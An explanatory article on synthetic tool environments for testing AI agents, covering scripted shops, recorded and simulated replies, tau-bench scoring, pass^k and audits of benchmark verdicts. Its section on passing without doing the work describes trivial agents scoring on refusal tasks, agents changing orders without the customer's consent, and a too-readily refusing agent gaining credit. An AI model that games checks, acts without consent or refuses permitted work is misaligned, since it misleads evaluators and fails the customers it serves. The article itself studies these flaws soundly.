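# Synthetic Tool Environments for Testing AI Agents, and Whether Their Results Hold with Real Tools

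## What synthetic tool environments are and what it means for a result to transfer

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can query a database, book a flight or send a payment by issuing requests that other software carries out. A synthetic tool environment replaces some or all of that software with stand-ins whose behavior a tester controls. Testers use these environments to learn how often an agent completes a task, which of several agents does best, and how agents fail, without giving the agents access to real accounts. The findings may not hold once real services replace the stand-ins, because real services time out, return incomplete results and accept ambiguous arguments.

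### The agent loop

The model receives a user's request and a description of each available tool, which gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. It then either answers in plain text or emits a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. A program around the model executes the call and appends the reply to the conversation, and the model continues until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model never runs a tool or receives its implementation, only the description and the result. This separation makes synthetic testing possible, because anything that returns a well-formed reply can replace the real tool.

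For example, a shop's support agent might have two tools, `get_order` and `refund_item`. A customer writes that the lamp in order A17 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The order also contains a kettle, which the customer is keeping.

| Tool call | Reply |
|---|---|
| `get_order(order_id="A17")` | `{"items": [{"id": "i1", "name": "kettle", "price": 30}, {"id": "i2", "name": "lamp", "price": 45}]}` |
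| `refund_item(order_id="A17", item_id="i2")` | `{"status": "refunded", "item_id": "i2", "amount": 45}` |

The agent then tells the customer that $45 is on its way. The ground truth, the outcome the tester defines as correct before the run, is one refund for the lamp and none for the kettle. A tester who owns the order database can compare it with that outcome after the run (an end-state check). Even in this task, the agent can fail by refunding the kettle, refunding the lamp twice, or announcing a refund without calling `refund_item`.

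Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Agentic AI Foundation). A program called an MCP server offers the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) specifies that the agent's software sends a `tools/list` request to get the tools' names, descriptions and argument schemas, and a `tools/call` request with a name and arguments to use a tool. There are two kinds of errors. A misspelled tool name produces a protocol error, which a model probably won't be able to fix. A refund request for an item that is not in the order produces a tool execution error, which is an ordinary reply with an error flag and, ideally, a hint that lets the model correct itself.

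Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the protocol's July 2026 version, which keeps the `tools/call` request but drops sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now returns an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument and can therefore get wrong. The same announcement reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main developer kits. A common interface appeals to testers because synthetic and production servers can accept the same messages, so testers can swap one for the other without changing the agent.

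### From scripted tools to live services

Environments differ in what stands behind the call. The table runs from the most controlled to the least.

| Environment | Source of the reply to `get_order` | What the tester controls | What is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tools | Ordinary code reading a stored order table | Starting data, tool behavior, every reply, the final state | At most the names, arguments and rules, if the tester copied them from a real tool |
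| Recorded replies | A log of earlier calls to the real shop | The contents of the log, and the response to calls outside it | The text of the replies, as of the day of recording |
| Language-model simulator | A language model that reads the tool's description and the call, and writes a plausible reply | The simulator's instructions and background data, but not each reply | Often only the tool's documentation |
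| Real software in a sandbox | A private copy of the shop's own software | Data, software version, network access, resets | The software's logic and error messages, without other users or outside services |
| Live tools | The shop's running service | The task and the scoring, often little else | Everything, including outages, rate limits and consequences |

Scripted tools work because most tools reduce to simple operations. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats every tool call as a read or a write on a database, so `get_order` is a read and `refund_item` is a write. If the starting data and the code are fixed, the same calls give the same replies. But a scripted tool reproduces only the behavior someone wrote into it. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), which tests tool selection with mocked outputs, notes that those outputs simplify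 tool failures, latency, partial results, authentication problems and ambiguous observations. A tester can add any of these to a script but has to anticipate them.

Realism rises unevenly down the table. A language-model simulator loses some of the repeatability of code but is still not a real system. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared their simulator with the coded tools of an existing benchmark, and its replies matched in 151 of 161 calls. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) measured how often a simulator gave exactly the same feedback to the same action, and the best model did so 93.3% of the time. *OccuBench* (2026) describes simulators that invented rooms, dropped people from a roster and enforced rules that appeared in no specification, so that agents with a correct plan failed. A sandboxed copy of the shop's software would be more repeatable and more real than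 a language-model simulator, but somebody has to obtain and run the software first.

Test suites often mix the types. *Firefly* (2026) looks up each call in a store of recorded ones and uses a language model to answer calls that nearly match a recorded one. Of the replies that reached the agent, 78.9% were byte-for-byte copies of real output. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) runs 1,000 tasks on 36 live production MCP servers whose endpoints return real rate limits and temporary errors, but it also pins each server's version, isolates it in a container and restarts it between runs.

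The reasons for giving up realism are mostly practical. A thousand test runs against a real shop would pay out a thousand refunds, and from the second run on, the agent would find the lamp already refunded. *ParaAgent* (2026) rejects live services for training because of cost, instability and privacy risks, and Castellani and colleagues add access keys, usage quotas and interfaces that change or disappear. Live testing also tends to cover the simpler tools. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) observes that the real services that are easy to access are often simple and read-only. `get_order` is therefore easy to test live, but `refund_item` is hard because a mistake costs money. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more scientific reason, that synthetic environments supply exact ground truth and let a tester isolate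 one capability at a time.

### The environment as a decision process

Researchers commonly describe such an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version whose main parts are a set of hidden states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function *R*, and an observation function *O* that determines what the agent sees. The agent never sees the state directly, so it chooses each action based on its past observations and actions.

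For tool use, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts as follows. The hidden state contains the user's actual intent, the real implementation of every tool and the current health of every service. The observation is the text of the conversation, the tool descriptions and the replies so far. An action is a tool name with its arguments, the transition executes the call, and the reward scores whether the call was right. In a scripted environment, the tester writes all of these parts. *Agent World Model* (2026), which generates such environments automatically, uses a database for the state, a tool interface for the actions, observations and transitions, and verification code for the reward.

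Suppose `refund_item` times out. Either the refund went through and the reply was lost, or nothing happened. These two hidden states produce the same observation, so the agent should call `get_order` again before retrying, assuming that its reply shows refunds. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) distinguishes a clean transition function, in which a valid call reliably returns the documented output, from a faulty one, in which it may not, and notes that the best policy under one can differ substantially from the best policy under the other. In a shop where nothing ever fails, checking the order after each refund wastes a call, so a test that scores efficiency will favor an agent that skips the check, even though that agent may issue the same refund twice in a real shop.

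The main departures from a clean test each have a place in this scheme:

- Noisy text enters through the observation. A customer types "lmap", or writes in another language. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, cite tests in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones. Models often picked the right tool but copied the user's own words into arguments where the software expected English.
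- Confusable tools enter through the action space, for instance when two servers both offer a tool called `refund_item`.
- Failed calls belong to the transition.
- Hidden costs belong to the reward. Two tools may both refund the lamp while one of them charges the shop a fee that a pass-or-fail score ignores.

Zhou and colleagues built 22 disturbances of this kind and applied them to 199 single-turn tasks across 21 models. Disturbed observations cut accuracy by less than 5%, failed calls by roughly 30%, and misleading information about tools' costs and speeds by roughly 40%. The ordering is informative, but the sizes don't estimate how much accuracy would fall in deployment. In the failed-call tests, the first call failed every time, and no live service was involved. Each disturbance matches a bug report or a published finding, which shows that the problem occurs in practice but not how often.

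### Three meanings of "it transfers"

A result transfers when it holds with real tools as well as synthetic ones. That result can be a score, a ranking of agents or a failure mode (a recurring way of going wrong). *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of simulated testing for robots, similarly requires a simulator to preserve success prediction, ranking and risk profile.

Liu and colleagues define the gap for an agent π as *G*(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π), where ψₛ is some measure computed in simulation and ψᵣ is the same measure computed in the real environment. The score transfers if *G* is close to zero. A ranking transfers if every agent that beats another in simulation also beats it in the real environment, even if their scores change. For example, if three agents complete 90%, 80% and 70% of refunds correctly in a scripted shop, and 65%, 55% and 45% in the real one, the ranking transfers but the simulated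 scores are 25 points too high. A company using the simulated results would choose the best agent, but it would expect one refund in ten to go wrong when in fact more than one in three would.

Image recognition has shown this pattern for years. *ImageNot* (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, but drastically different in other respects. The key model designs ranked identically on both, even though accuracy typically drops sharply under much smaller changes. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main thing benchmarks have to offer other scientists.

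We can't safely assume the same for agents, but the closest evidence with tools is encouraging. *C-World* (2026) ran the same 50 tasks with synthesized replies and with real services, and the two rankings of models had a Spearman correlation of 0.883 (1 would mean identical order). That supports using the simulator to compare models, but not reading its scores as real success rates. Results transferred less well in robotics, where *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models in simulation and on physical robots. It found rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on the measure, and every model did worse on the physical robots. In contrast, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a video-based simulator that underestimated a robot's absolute success, though it predicted fairly well which kinds of unfamiliar conditions would hurt the robot's performance more.

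Moving from synthetic to real tools can change how agents rank only if the gap between their synthetic and real scores differs from agent to agent. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) found such differences in text-based simulators that skipped over constraints. Tasks appeared solved but failed when the same actions ran in the real environment, and weak agents' scores were inflated the most. Even a small change in scores can reorder agents that are close together. When *OccuBench* replaced one capable simulator with another, 24 of 28 pairs of agents kept their order, and the four that flipped were all mid-ranked pairs with similar scores. Scores can also depend on which language model plays the simulated customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites tests on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which this choice moved agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage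 points.

Failure modes can transfer, or fail to transfer, independently of both. Imagine an agent that handles 80 of 100 refunds correctly in the scripted shop and 80 of 100 in the real one. In the scripted shop, all 20 failures are kettle refunds, because the agent confuses kettles with lamps. In the real shop, all 20 are lamps refunded twice after a timeout, which the script never produced. The score has transferred exactly, but a developer who spends a month teaching the agent to tell kettles from lamps will not prevent any of the real failures. The scripted test would also have passed the agent on double refunds, which is a false clearance. A failure mode can also transfer when its frequency does not. For example, an agent may invent an order's contents after a failed lookup in both settings, but do so far more often in the one where lookups fail more.

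## Scripted environments and the checks that decide success

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has two scripted customer service environments, one for a retailer and one for an airline. Several later test suites extend its design, and other researchers have audited its scoring closely enough to estimate how often it is wrong.

### One task, from database to verdict

The retail environment starts from a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can reach this data only through 15 tools, which are deterministic Python functions. Seven of them write to the database. The agent also receives a policy document with the shop's rules. The code enforces some of these rules. For instance, a tool returns an error if a payment method isn't in the customer's profile. The code doesn't check other rules, so the agent has to follow them on its own. In the airline environment,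 for example, the policy sets a baggage allowance for each membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters.

A task consists of a script for the customer and an answer key, and the agent sees neither. In one retail task, a language model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If Mei has to choose, she wants whichever option saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The answer key lists one write, which is the return of the bottle, and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64", that must appear in the agent's messages.

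The run then has four steps:

1. The environment loads a fresh copy of the database, and the simulated Mei makes her request.
2. The agent looks up her order, applies the policy and talks to her, using at most 30 messages and tool calls.
3. When the simulated Mei ends the conversation, the environment compares the database with the goal state, which is the starting database plus the one correct return.
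4. A second check searches the agent's messages for the two strings.

The reward is *r* = *r*_action × *r*_output. Both factors are 0 or 1, so a run that fails either check fails overall. The agent may look at ten orders before it finds the right one, and Mei may word her request differently each time, but neither affects the result.

This only works if each task has exactly one right outcome. If Mei's script didn't specify how she wants to choose, a competent agent could end with either the return or the exchange, and the check would mark one of them wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks it rarely or never solved. This procedure finds tasks whose check marks correct work wrong, but it is much worse at finding tasks whose check passes incorrect work, because those look like easy tasks for the agent.

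*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose simulated customers have tools of their own. In one task, a customer's phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can't touch the phone, so it must talk the customer through both fixes. A program assembles these tasks from parts. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, the tool calls that fix it, and an assertion, a yes-or-no test of the final state, such as whether the phone is connected. Fifteen groups of faults combine into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program also confirms that the full solution satisfies every assertion and that the problem persists until the last step, so an agent that does nothing should fail.

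Exact comparison of whole databases catches any stray write, but it rejects legitimate outcomes that the answer key leaves out. Assertions tend to make the opposite error, accepting bad outcomes, because each one covers only the property it tests. An assertion that phone service was restored accepts every way of restoring it, so an agent that also switched the customer to a more expensive plan would pass unless another assertion covered the plan.

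### What a fixed environment makes possible

The first advantage of a scripted environment is that the test stays the same over time. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use that relies partly on live websites. Changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's measured success on them by 28 percentage points, although the agent itself had not changed. In τ-bench, by contrast, the order table stays the same until somebody edits it.

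Fixed tools also make it easier to tell why a run failed, because a service outage can't be the cause. Yao and colleagues read 115 retail runs by GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model at the time, and found 40 failures. Four came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's script, and the agent caused the other 36. In just over half of those 36, the agent passed wrong arguments to a tool or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in the rest it completed only part of the request.

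The simulated customer can also cause a task to fail. Barres and colleagues had annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. In 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones, the customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task, such as stating a goal that contradicted the script. GPT-4.1 failed 44% of airline tasks, so if the annotated sample is typical, the customer could account for about 30% of those failures. The customer made such mistakes in only 6% of the phone company conversations, where its tools and the state of the phone limit what it can do.

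Logging every state helps show how an agent failed as well as how often. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten deterministic websites that record each step of a run. Three small agents had similar success rates (34% to 37%) but failed in different ways. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl (49.2% of tasks against 43.3%), but then more often got the final action wrong. Because all agents act on the same sites, the researchers could also compare a successful and a failed run of the same task and find the last state they shared. The failed run went wrong at the next action. This comparison is harder on a live site, where two runs may never share exactly the same state.

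Testers can also change one thing and keep the rest the same. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from GPT-4o's instructions, its success on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but on retail tasks only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Most of its retail success therefore came from common sense about shops rather than from the rules, so it might do worse in a real shop with unusual rules. When Barres and colleagues gave the agent the customer's tools in the phone tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 18 percentage points more often, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model trained to reason at length, 25 points more often. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in guiding the customer. With live services, something else that changed between the two sets of runs might have caused either difference.

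### Why one run is not enough

A model can behave differently from run to run even in a fixed environment. In the τ² experiments, Barres and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0, but results still varied between repeated runs of the same task. One different word from the agent can prompt a different answer from the customer, causing two runs that began identically to diverge.

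Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this, defined as the chance that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. Take 6 successes in 8 runs. Pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs and 15 ways to choose four of the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21.

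Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32, but this method gives results that are too high on average. The 0.75 is itself an estimate, and taking the fourth power raises overestimates more than it lowers underestimates. Counting groups avoids this bias but requires at least *k* runs of each task.

The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The same eight runs give a pass@4 of 1, because any four include at least two successes. Pass@k suits programming tasks, where tests can identify an attempt that works. It suits customer service less well, because an agent gets only one attempt at handling a customer's refund request.

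Pass^k also shows how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. An agent with a 75% chance of solving each task has a pass^4 of 0.32, while one that always solves three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average success but a pass^4 of 0.75. GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on average. If it had had that chance on each task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The measured value was just under 25%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

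These numbers don't include the variation an agent would face with real tools. The model and the simulated customer vary from run to run, but the scripted tools don't. If outages ruined 5% of runs in the real shop, independently of everything else, pass^4 would be 19% lower.

Scores have risen since 2024, when GPT-4o led with 61% on the retail tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. In 2025, Barres and colleagues measured 74% and 56% for GPT-4.1, but only 34% on the phone company tasks. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, gives later airline results on τ²-bench: 60.0% for GPT-5, 47.5% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and about 40% for Mistral-Large-3. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models probably do better. The scores are less comparable than they look, because Barres and colleagues revised the retail and airline tasks before using them. Some of the answer keys are also wrong,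 so 100% isn't a sensible target.

### Passing without doing the work

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only an empty response passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than GPT-4o, and 6.0% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent also produces by doing nothing. Repeating the tasks doesn't expose the problem, because the empty agent scores 38% on pass^k for every *k*. Its lead over GPT-4o would therefore grow in a test that emphasized reliability.

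A second trivial agent, which prints the entire database, passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. It passed every task the empty agent passed, plus a few whose required string appears somewhere in the data.

These results affect comparisons between agents as well as individual scores. Suppose one agent refuses too readily and another is too willing to help. In a benchmark where 38% of tasks call for no change, the first agent gets credit that it wouldn't earn with real customers, unless they ask for forbidden things equally often. Reporting scores on the refusal tasks separately would show the difference between the two agents.

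Zhu and colleagues propose three requirements for checks on a final state. The answer key should include every state a successful run can reach. The comparison should cover the parts of the state that the task shouldn't affect, as well as those it should. The goal should be complex enough that an agent can't reach it through trivial changes. τ-bench meets the second requirement well because it compares the whole database, but its refusal tasks didn't meet the third.

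### How often the verdict is wrong

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the official verdicts on 496 runs with the judgments of three experts, who spent 89 hours reviewing the traces. The experts disagreed with 92 verdicts, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | What decides success | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database comparison and text checks | 11 of 112 (9.8%) |
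| BFCL v4 | Matching of calls and simulated state | 40 of 200 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A language model looks for required claims in the answer | 12 of 89 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | A language model judges the run | 29 of 95 (30.5%) |

The overall figure of 18.5% depends on how many runs each benchmark contributed, and only one agent ran on each, so it isn't an error rate for tool benchmarks in general. The individual rows are more useful. The two code-based checks were wrong in 16.3% of cases combined, and the two language-model judges in 22.3%. Replacing a rigid check with a judge therefore doesn't obviously help, and it adds another source of variation. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent through LiveMCPBench 23 times, its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, although some of that spread came from the agent.

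In BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the check often failed runs over punctuation or over data fields unrelated to the request. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) also reports that BFCL's tool descriptions are unusually repetitive. In τ²-bench, the check gave 11 wrong verdicts, failing good work eight times and passing bad work three times. Because these errors partly cancel out, the score was too low by five tasks, or 4.5 percentage points. But a developer reading the failures to decide what to fix would find eight where the agent's work was good.

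In one of the false failures, a customer canceled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The final database and all five expected tool calls were correct, but the text check required "1628", a total that included canceled reservations. In one of the false passes, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed for the same reason the empty agent did, because the goal state was an unchanged database.

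The audit also has weaknesses. Vaghasiya and colleagues label the $708 case as a retail task, though it concerns flights. Two of the four authors work at CoreThink AI, and the paper promotes a new benchmark, Tool-Veritas, whose verdicts matched expert judgment in 401 of 420 runs. Those runs used different tasks, so the higher agreement doesn't show that Tool-Veritas would do better on the same material. But the individual cases are easy to check against the traces, and the "1628" error is an error regardless of how good Tool-Veritas is.

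### When the rules allow more than one answer

Some wrong verdicts come from ambiguities in the policy document rather than from the check. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows a cabin upgrade on any reservation. It doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. If one agent tries this and another refuses, the answer key counts only one of them as correct.

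Cao found 7 such tasks among the 50 in the airline set of τ²-bench and compared three models on them, with four runs per task.

| Model | Seven ambiguous tasks | Other 43 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-5 came first on the clear tasks and last on the seven ambiguous ones. Cao argues that difficulty can't explain this, since harder tasks should hurt the strongest model least. A plausible explanation is that an agent gets credit on the ambiguous tasks when it happens to resolve the ambiguity the way the annotator did, though seven tasks are too few to settle the matter. Dropping them widens GPT-5's lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 percentage points, so a flawed answer key can change the apparent gap between two agents.

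The retail policy also has gaps, but they caused no problems. It allows an order to be modified only once but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. This has no effect in practice because the code moves a modified order out of the "pending" status and blocks further changes. The retail tools contain 32 such checks, compared with 18 in the airline tools. An agent may therefore do well in the retail environment only because the code blocks its mistakes, and it would have less protection in a real shop with laxer software.

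A tool's description may also not match its code. Suppose the description of `get_order` says it returns past refunds, but the function omits them. If a refund request times out after the refund has gone through, an agent that rightly checks the order sees no refund, tries again, and pays the customer twice. The end-state check correctly detects the double refund, but it is wrong to count this as the agent's error, because the agent had only the description to go on. Running a known correct solution through the tools wouldn't necessarily reveal the mismatch, because that solution may never call `get_order`.

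### Harm that leaves no trace

An agent can reach the correct final state by acting unacceptably. The retail policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit consent before any change, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue the right return without asking and still pass. Privacy failures are harder to detect because they can leave the database unchanged, as when the agent reads a stranger's order and tells the customer the address.

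Writes can also cancel each other out. An agent that changes a delivery address by mistake and corrects it two calls later leaves the same database as one that never made the mistake. Nothing happens between those calls in the scripted shop, but in a real one the warehouse might print a label or the customer might get an alarming email. The scripted result is then a false clearance, even though the faulty action occurred during the test.

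τ²-bench can require particular actions as well as a particular end state. That catches a missing step, but it doesn't forbid an extra one. For that, the tester needs rules that apply to the whole record of the run, for example that no write may precede the customer's consent. Scripted environments make such rules cheap to add, because the tester already has every call and every intermediate state.

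### What the repairs changed

Yao and colleagues corrected the four faulty customer scripts they had found. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues split the scoring criteria into categories and ran each old task to look for missing instructions or multiple solutions, but errors remained. *PolicyBank* (2026) cites later audits that found answer keys contradicting the policy documents, and points to a corrected task set from Amazon, `tau2-bench-verified`. The unchanged-database problem also remained in at least one retail task, the one where the agent transferred the customer instead of returning the orders.

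Fixing a faulty check can change scores substantially. Zhu and colleagues helped revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. One check had counted an attack as successful if a `SLEEP` command appeared in the database log, even if the database had not executed it. This mistake alone had inflated success by 32.5%.

The next version of the customer-service tests, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified. It revised customer scripts and answer keys but left the policy text unchanged. As a result, two tasks now have opposite correct answers about upgrading a basic economy ticket, with one permitting the workaround and the other requiring a refusal, each because of what its customer's script says. Cao recommends adding one clarifying sentence to the policy, which would also settle the question for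 future tasks. Because more than half of the tasks changed, airline scores on τ³-bench can't be compared directly with those on τ²-bench, even for the same model.

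## Tools played back from recordings or imitated by a language model

Writing a tool as code takes a programmer who knows how the tool behaves, which is impractical when agents need thousands of services. ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, instead let agents call real services through RapidAPI, a marketplace for programming interfaces (APIs). Many of those services soon changed or disappeared. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) called them again for *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. They also reran four of ToolBench's agent setups, and all four scored lower than originally reported. New agents tested on ToolBench would therefore have been compared with scores recorded when more of the services worked.

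### Stored reply, real call, simulated reply

StableToolBench puts a server between the agent and the services. The server handles each call in up to three steps:

1. It looks for a stored reply to the same call, meaning the same tool with the same arguments, and returns it if there is one.
2. If there is none, it calls the real service and returns that reply.
3. If the real service is unavailable, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply based on the tool's documentation and up to five stored replies from the same API.

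The server then stores the new reply, so the next agent that makes the same call gets the same answer. To test this design, Guo and colleagues switched off half of the working tools. Scores fell considerably when agents called the services directly, but hardly changed when they went through the server. This shows that the scores are stable, but it doesn't show that the replies are accurate. When a user wants today's weather, Guo and colleagues require only that the simulator return a reasonable temperature, so an agent can pass with an invented temperature.

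Storing simulated replies alongside real ones also makes it harder to tell which data came from a real service. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests travel planning for groups, keeps simulated replies in a separate file. Researchers can later send the calls that got simulated replies to the real services and add the real replies to the store.

A store of replies works best for the agents that filled it. StableToolBench's store had replies for about 97% of calls from the four setups whose earlier runs had contributed to it. For two newer models, it covered 91% and 88% of calls when they worked through a task step by step, but only 76% and 78% when they used a search method that tries several branches. An agent that explores more therefore receives more simulated replies, so comparing agents partly means comparing real tools with simulated ones. The store's size is a poor guide to its coverage,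 since an earlier version with 92% of the final entries covered only about 35% of calls.

Some misses are trivial, such as a city's name written slightly differently. *Firefly* has a language model look for a stored call with the same meaning and return its real output unchanged. If no stored call matches, the model returns an error. This reduces but doesn't eliminate invented data, because the model still writes some replies itself. It also penalizes an agent for using a valid approach that nobody had recorded.

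Tools that change something are harder to replay because a stored reply can go out of date. Suppose the stored reply to `get_order(order_id="A17")` dates from before the lamp refund. The same call after the refund has the same arguments, so the server returns the old reply, and an agent that checks the order after a timeout may refund the lamp again.

Playing replies back in their original order would avoid this, but only if the new agent took the same steps as the old one. *The Replay Gap* (2026) measured how often the steps differ when a different model takes over early in a recorded run. The new model's first action differed from the recorded one in about three-quarters of cases. Control runs without a switch differed in 35% of cases in one set of tests and 6% in the other, so chance explains only part of the difference. A tester who scored the new model against the rest of the recording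 would have judged 92–97% of its decisions in situations that never arose in its own run.

### A simulator with no database

A language-model simulator can answer calls that nobody has recorded. *OccuBench* defines one as a function

(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) = *f*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; *c*),

where *s*ₜ is the current state, *a*ₜ is the agent's tool call, *o*ₜ₊₁ is the reply, and θ stands for the language model's weights. The configuration *c* contains the simulator's instructions, the tool descriptions, the starting data and an explanation of each data field. A tester can create a new environment by writing a new configuration, which is how OccuBench covers 100 kinds of professional work, including emergency triage and customs processing. The tester can also inject faults by adding a few lines to the instructions.

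The equation would fit a scripted environment too, but there *s*ₜ is a database. In OccuBench, the state exists only implicitly in the text the model has in its context. To answer a call, the model must work out the current state from the starting data and every call and reply since. Here is how that could go wrong with the lamp:

| Tool call | Scripted shop | One possible simulated run |
|---|---|---|
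| `get_order("A17")` | Kettle $30, lamp $45 | Kettle $30, lamp $45 |
| `refund_item("A17", "i2")` | Refunded, $45 | Refunded, $45 |
| `get_order("A17")` | Kettle $30, lamp $45 (refunded) | Kettle $30, lamp $45 |

The simulator's third reply can contradict its second. Its context lists the lamp as unrefunded twice, in the starting data and in its own first reply, and only one line reports the refund. If the agent now issues another refund, the simulator may approve it. There is no database for an end-state check to count refunds in, so OccuBench scores the record of the run against a rubric.

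A simulator can also be consistent but wrong. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent tried to put down a tissue box, which the real game would not have allowed. The simulator treated the move as successful, and all its later replies were consistent with that error, so a tester checking them for contradictions would have found none. The agent continued sensibly from there, but the same actions did not complete the task in the real game.

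### The same agents under three simulators

OccuBench tested how much the choice of simulator matters by running eight agents on the same tasks with three different models as the simulator. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed under each simulator, and the last column lists the agent's ranks in the same order.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator | Ranks |
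|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% | 2, 2, 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% | 3, 3, 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% | 4, 6, 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% | 5, 4, 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% | 6, 8, 8 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% | 7, 5, 7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 8, 7, 6 |

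The Gemini and Qwen simulators agreed on the order of 24 of the 28 pairs of agents, or 85.7%. In one of the four reversals, Kimi K2.5 beat MiniMax M2.7 by 10 percentage points under Gemini but lost to it by 2 points under Qwen. OccuBench attributes the reversals to small gaps between mid-ranked agents, which doesn't explain this one.

GPT-5.2 was the best agent but the worst simulator. Agents completed an average of 29.3% of tasks when GPT-5.2 simulated the tools, compared with 67.9% with Gemini and 63.4% with Qwen. The comparison favors Gemini somewhat, because OccuBench built its tasks with Gemini as the simulator and kept only those that agents could solve in that setup. But Qwen had the same disadvantage as GPT-5.2 and still came close to Gemini's average.

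The three simulator errors mentioned earlier come from runs in which GPT-5.2 wrote the replies and Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent:

- **Invented state.** The task was to discharge a patient from an emergency room and move another patient into the vacated room. The simulator added two empty rooms that weren't in the starting data, and the agent used one of them.
- **Omitted entities.** The agent had to pass a support ticket to a database specialist. The simulator's staff list left out the specialist, so the agent chose a manager.
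- **Invented rules.** The agent had to authorize a return. The simulator compared the 2023 delivery date with the current date and refused because the 30-day return window had expired, although the task didn't call for that check.

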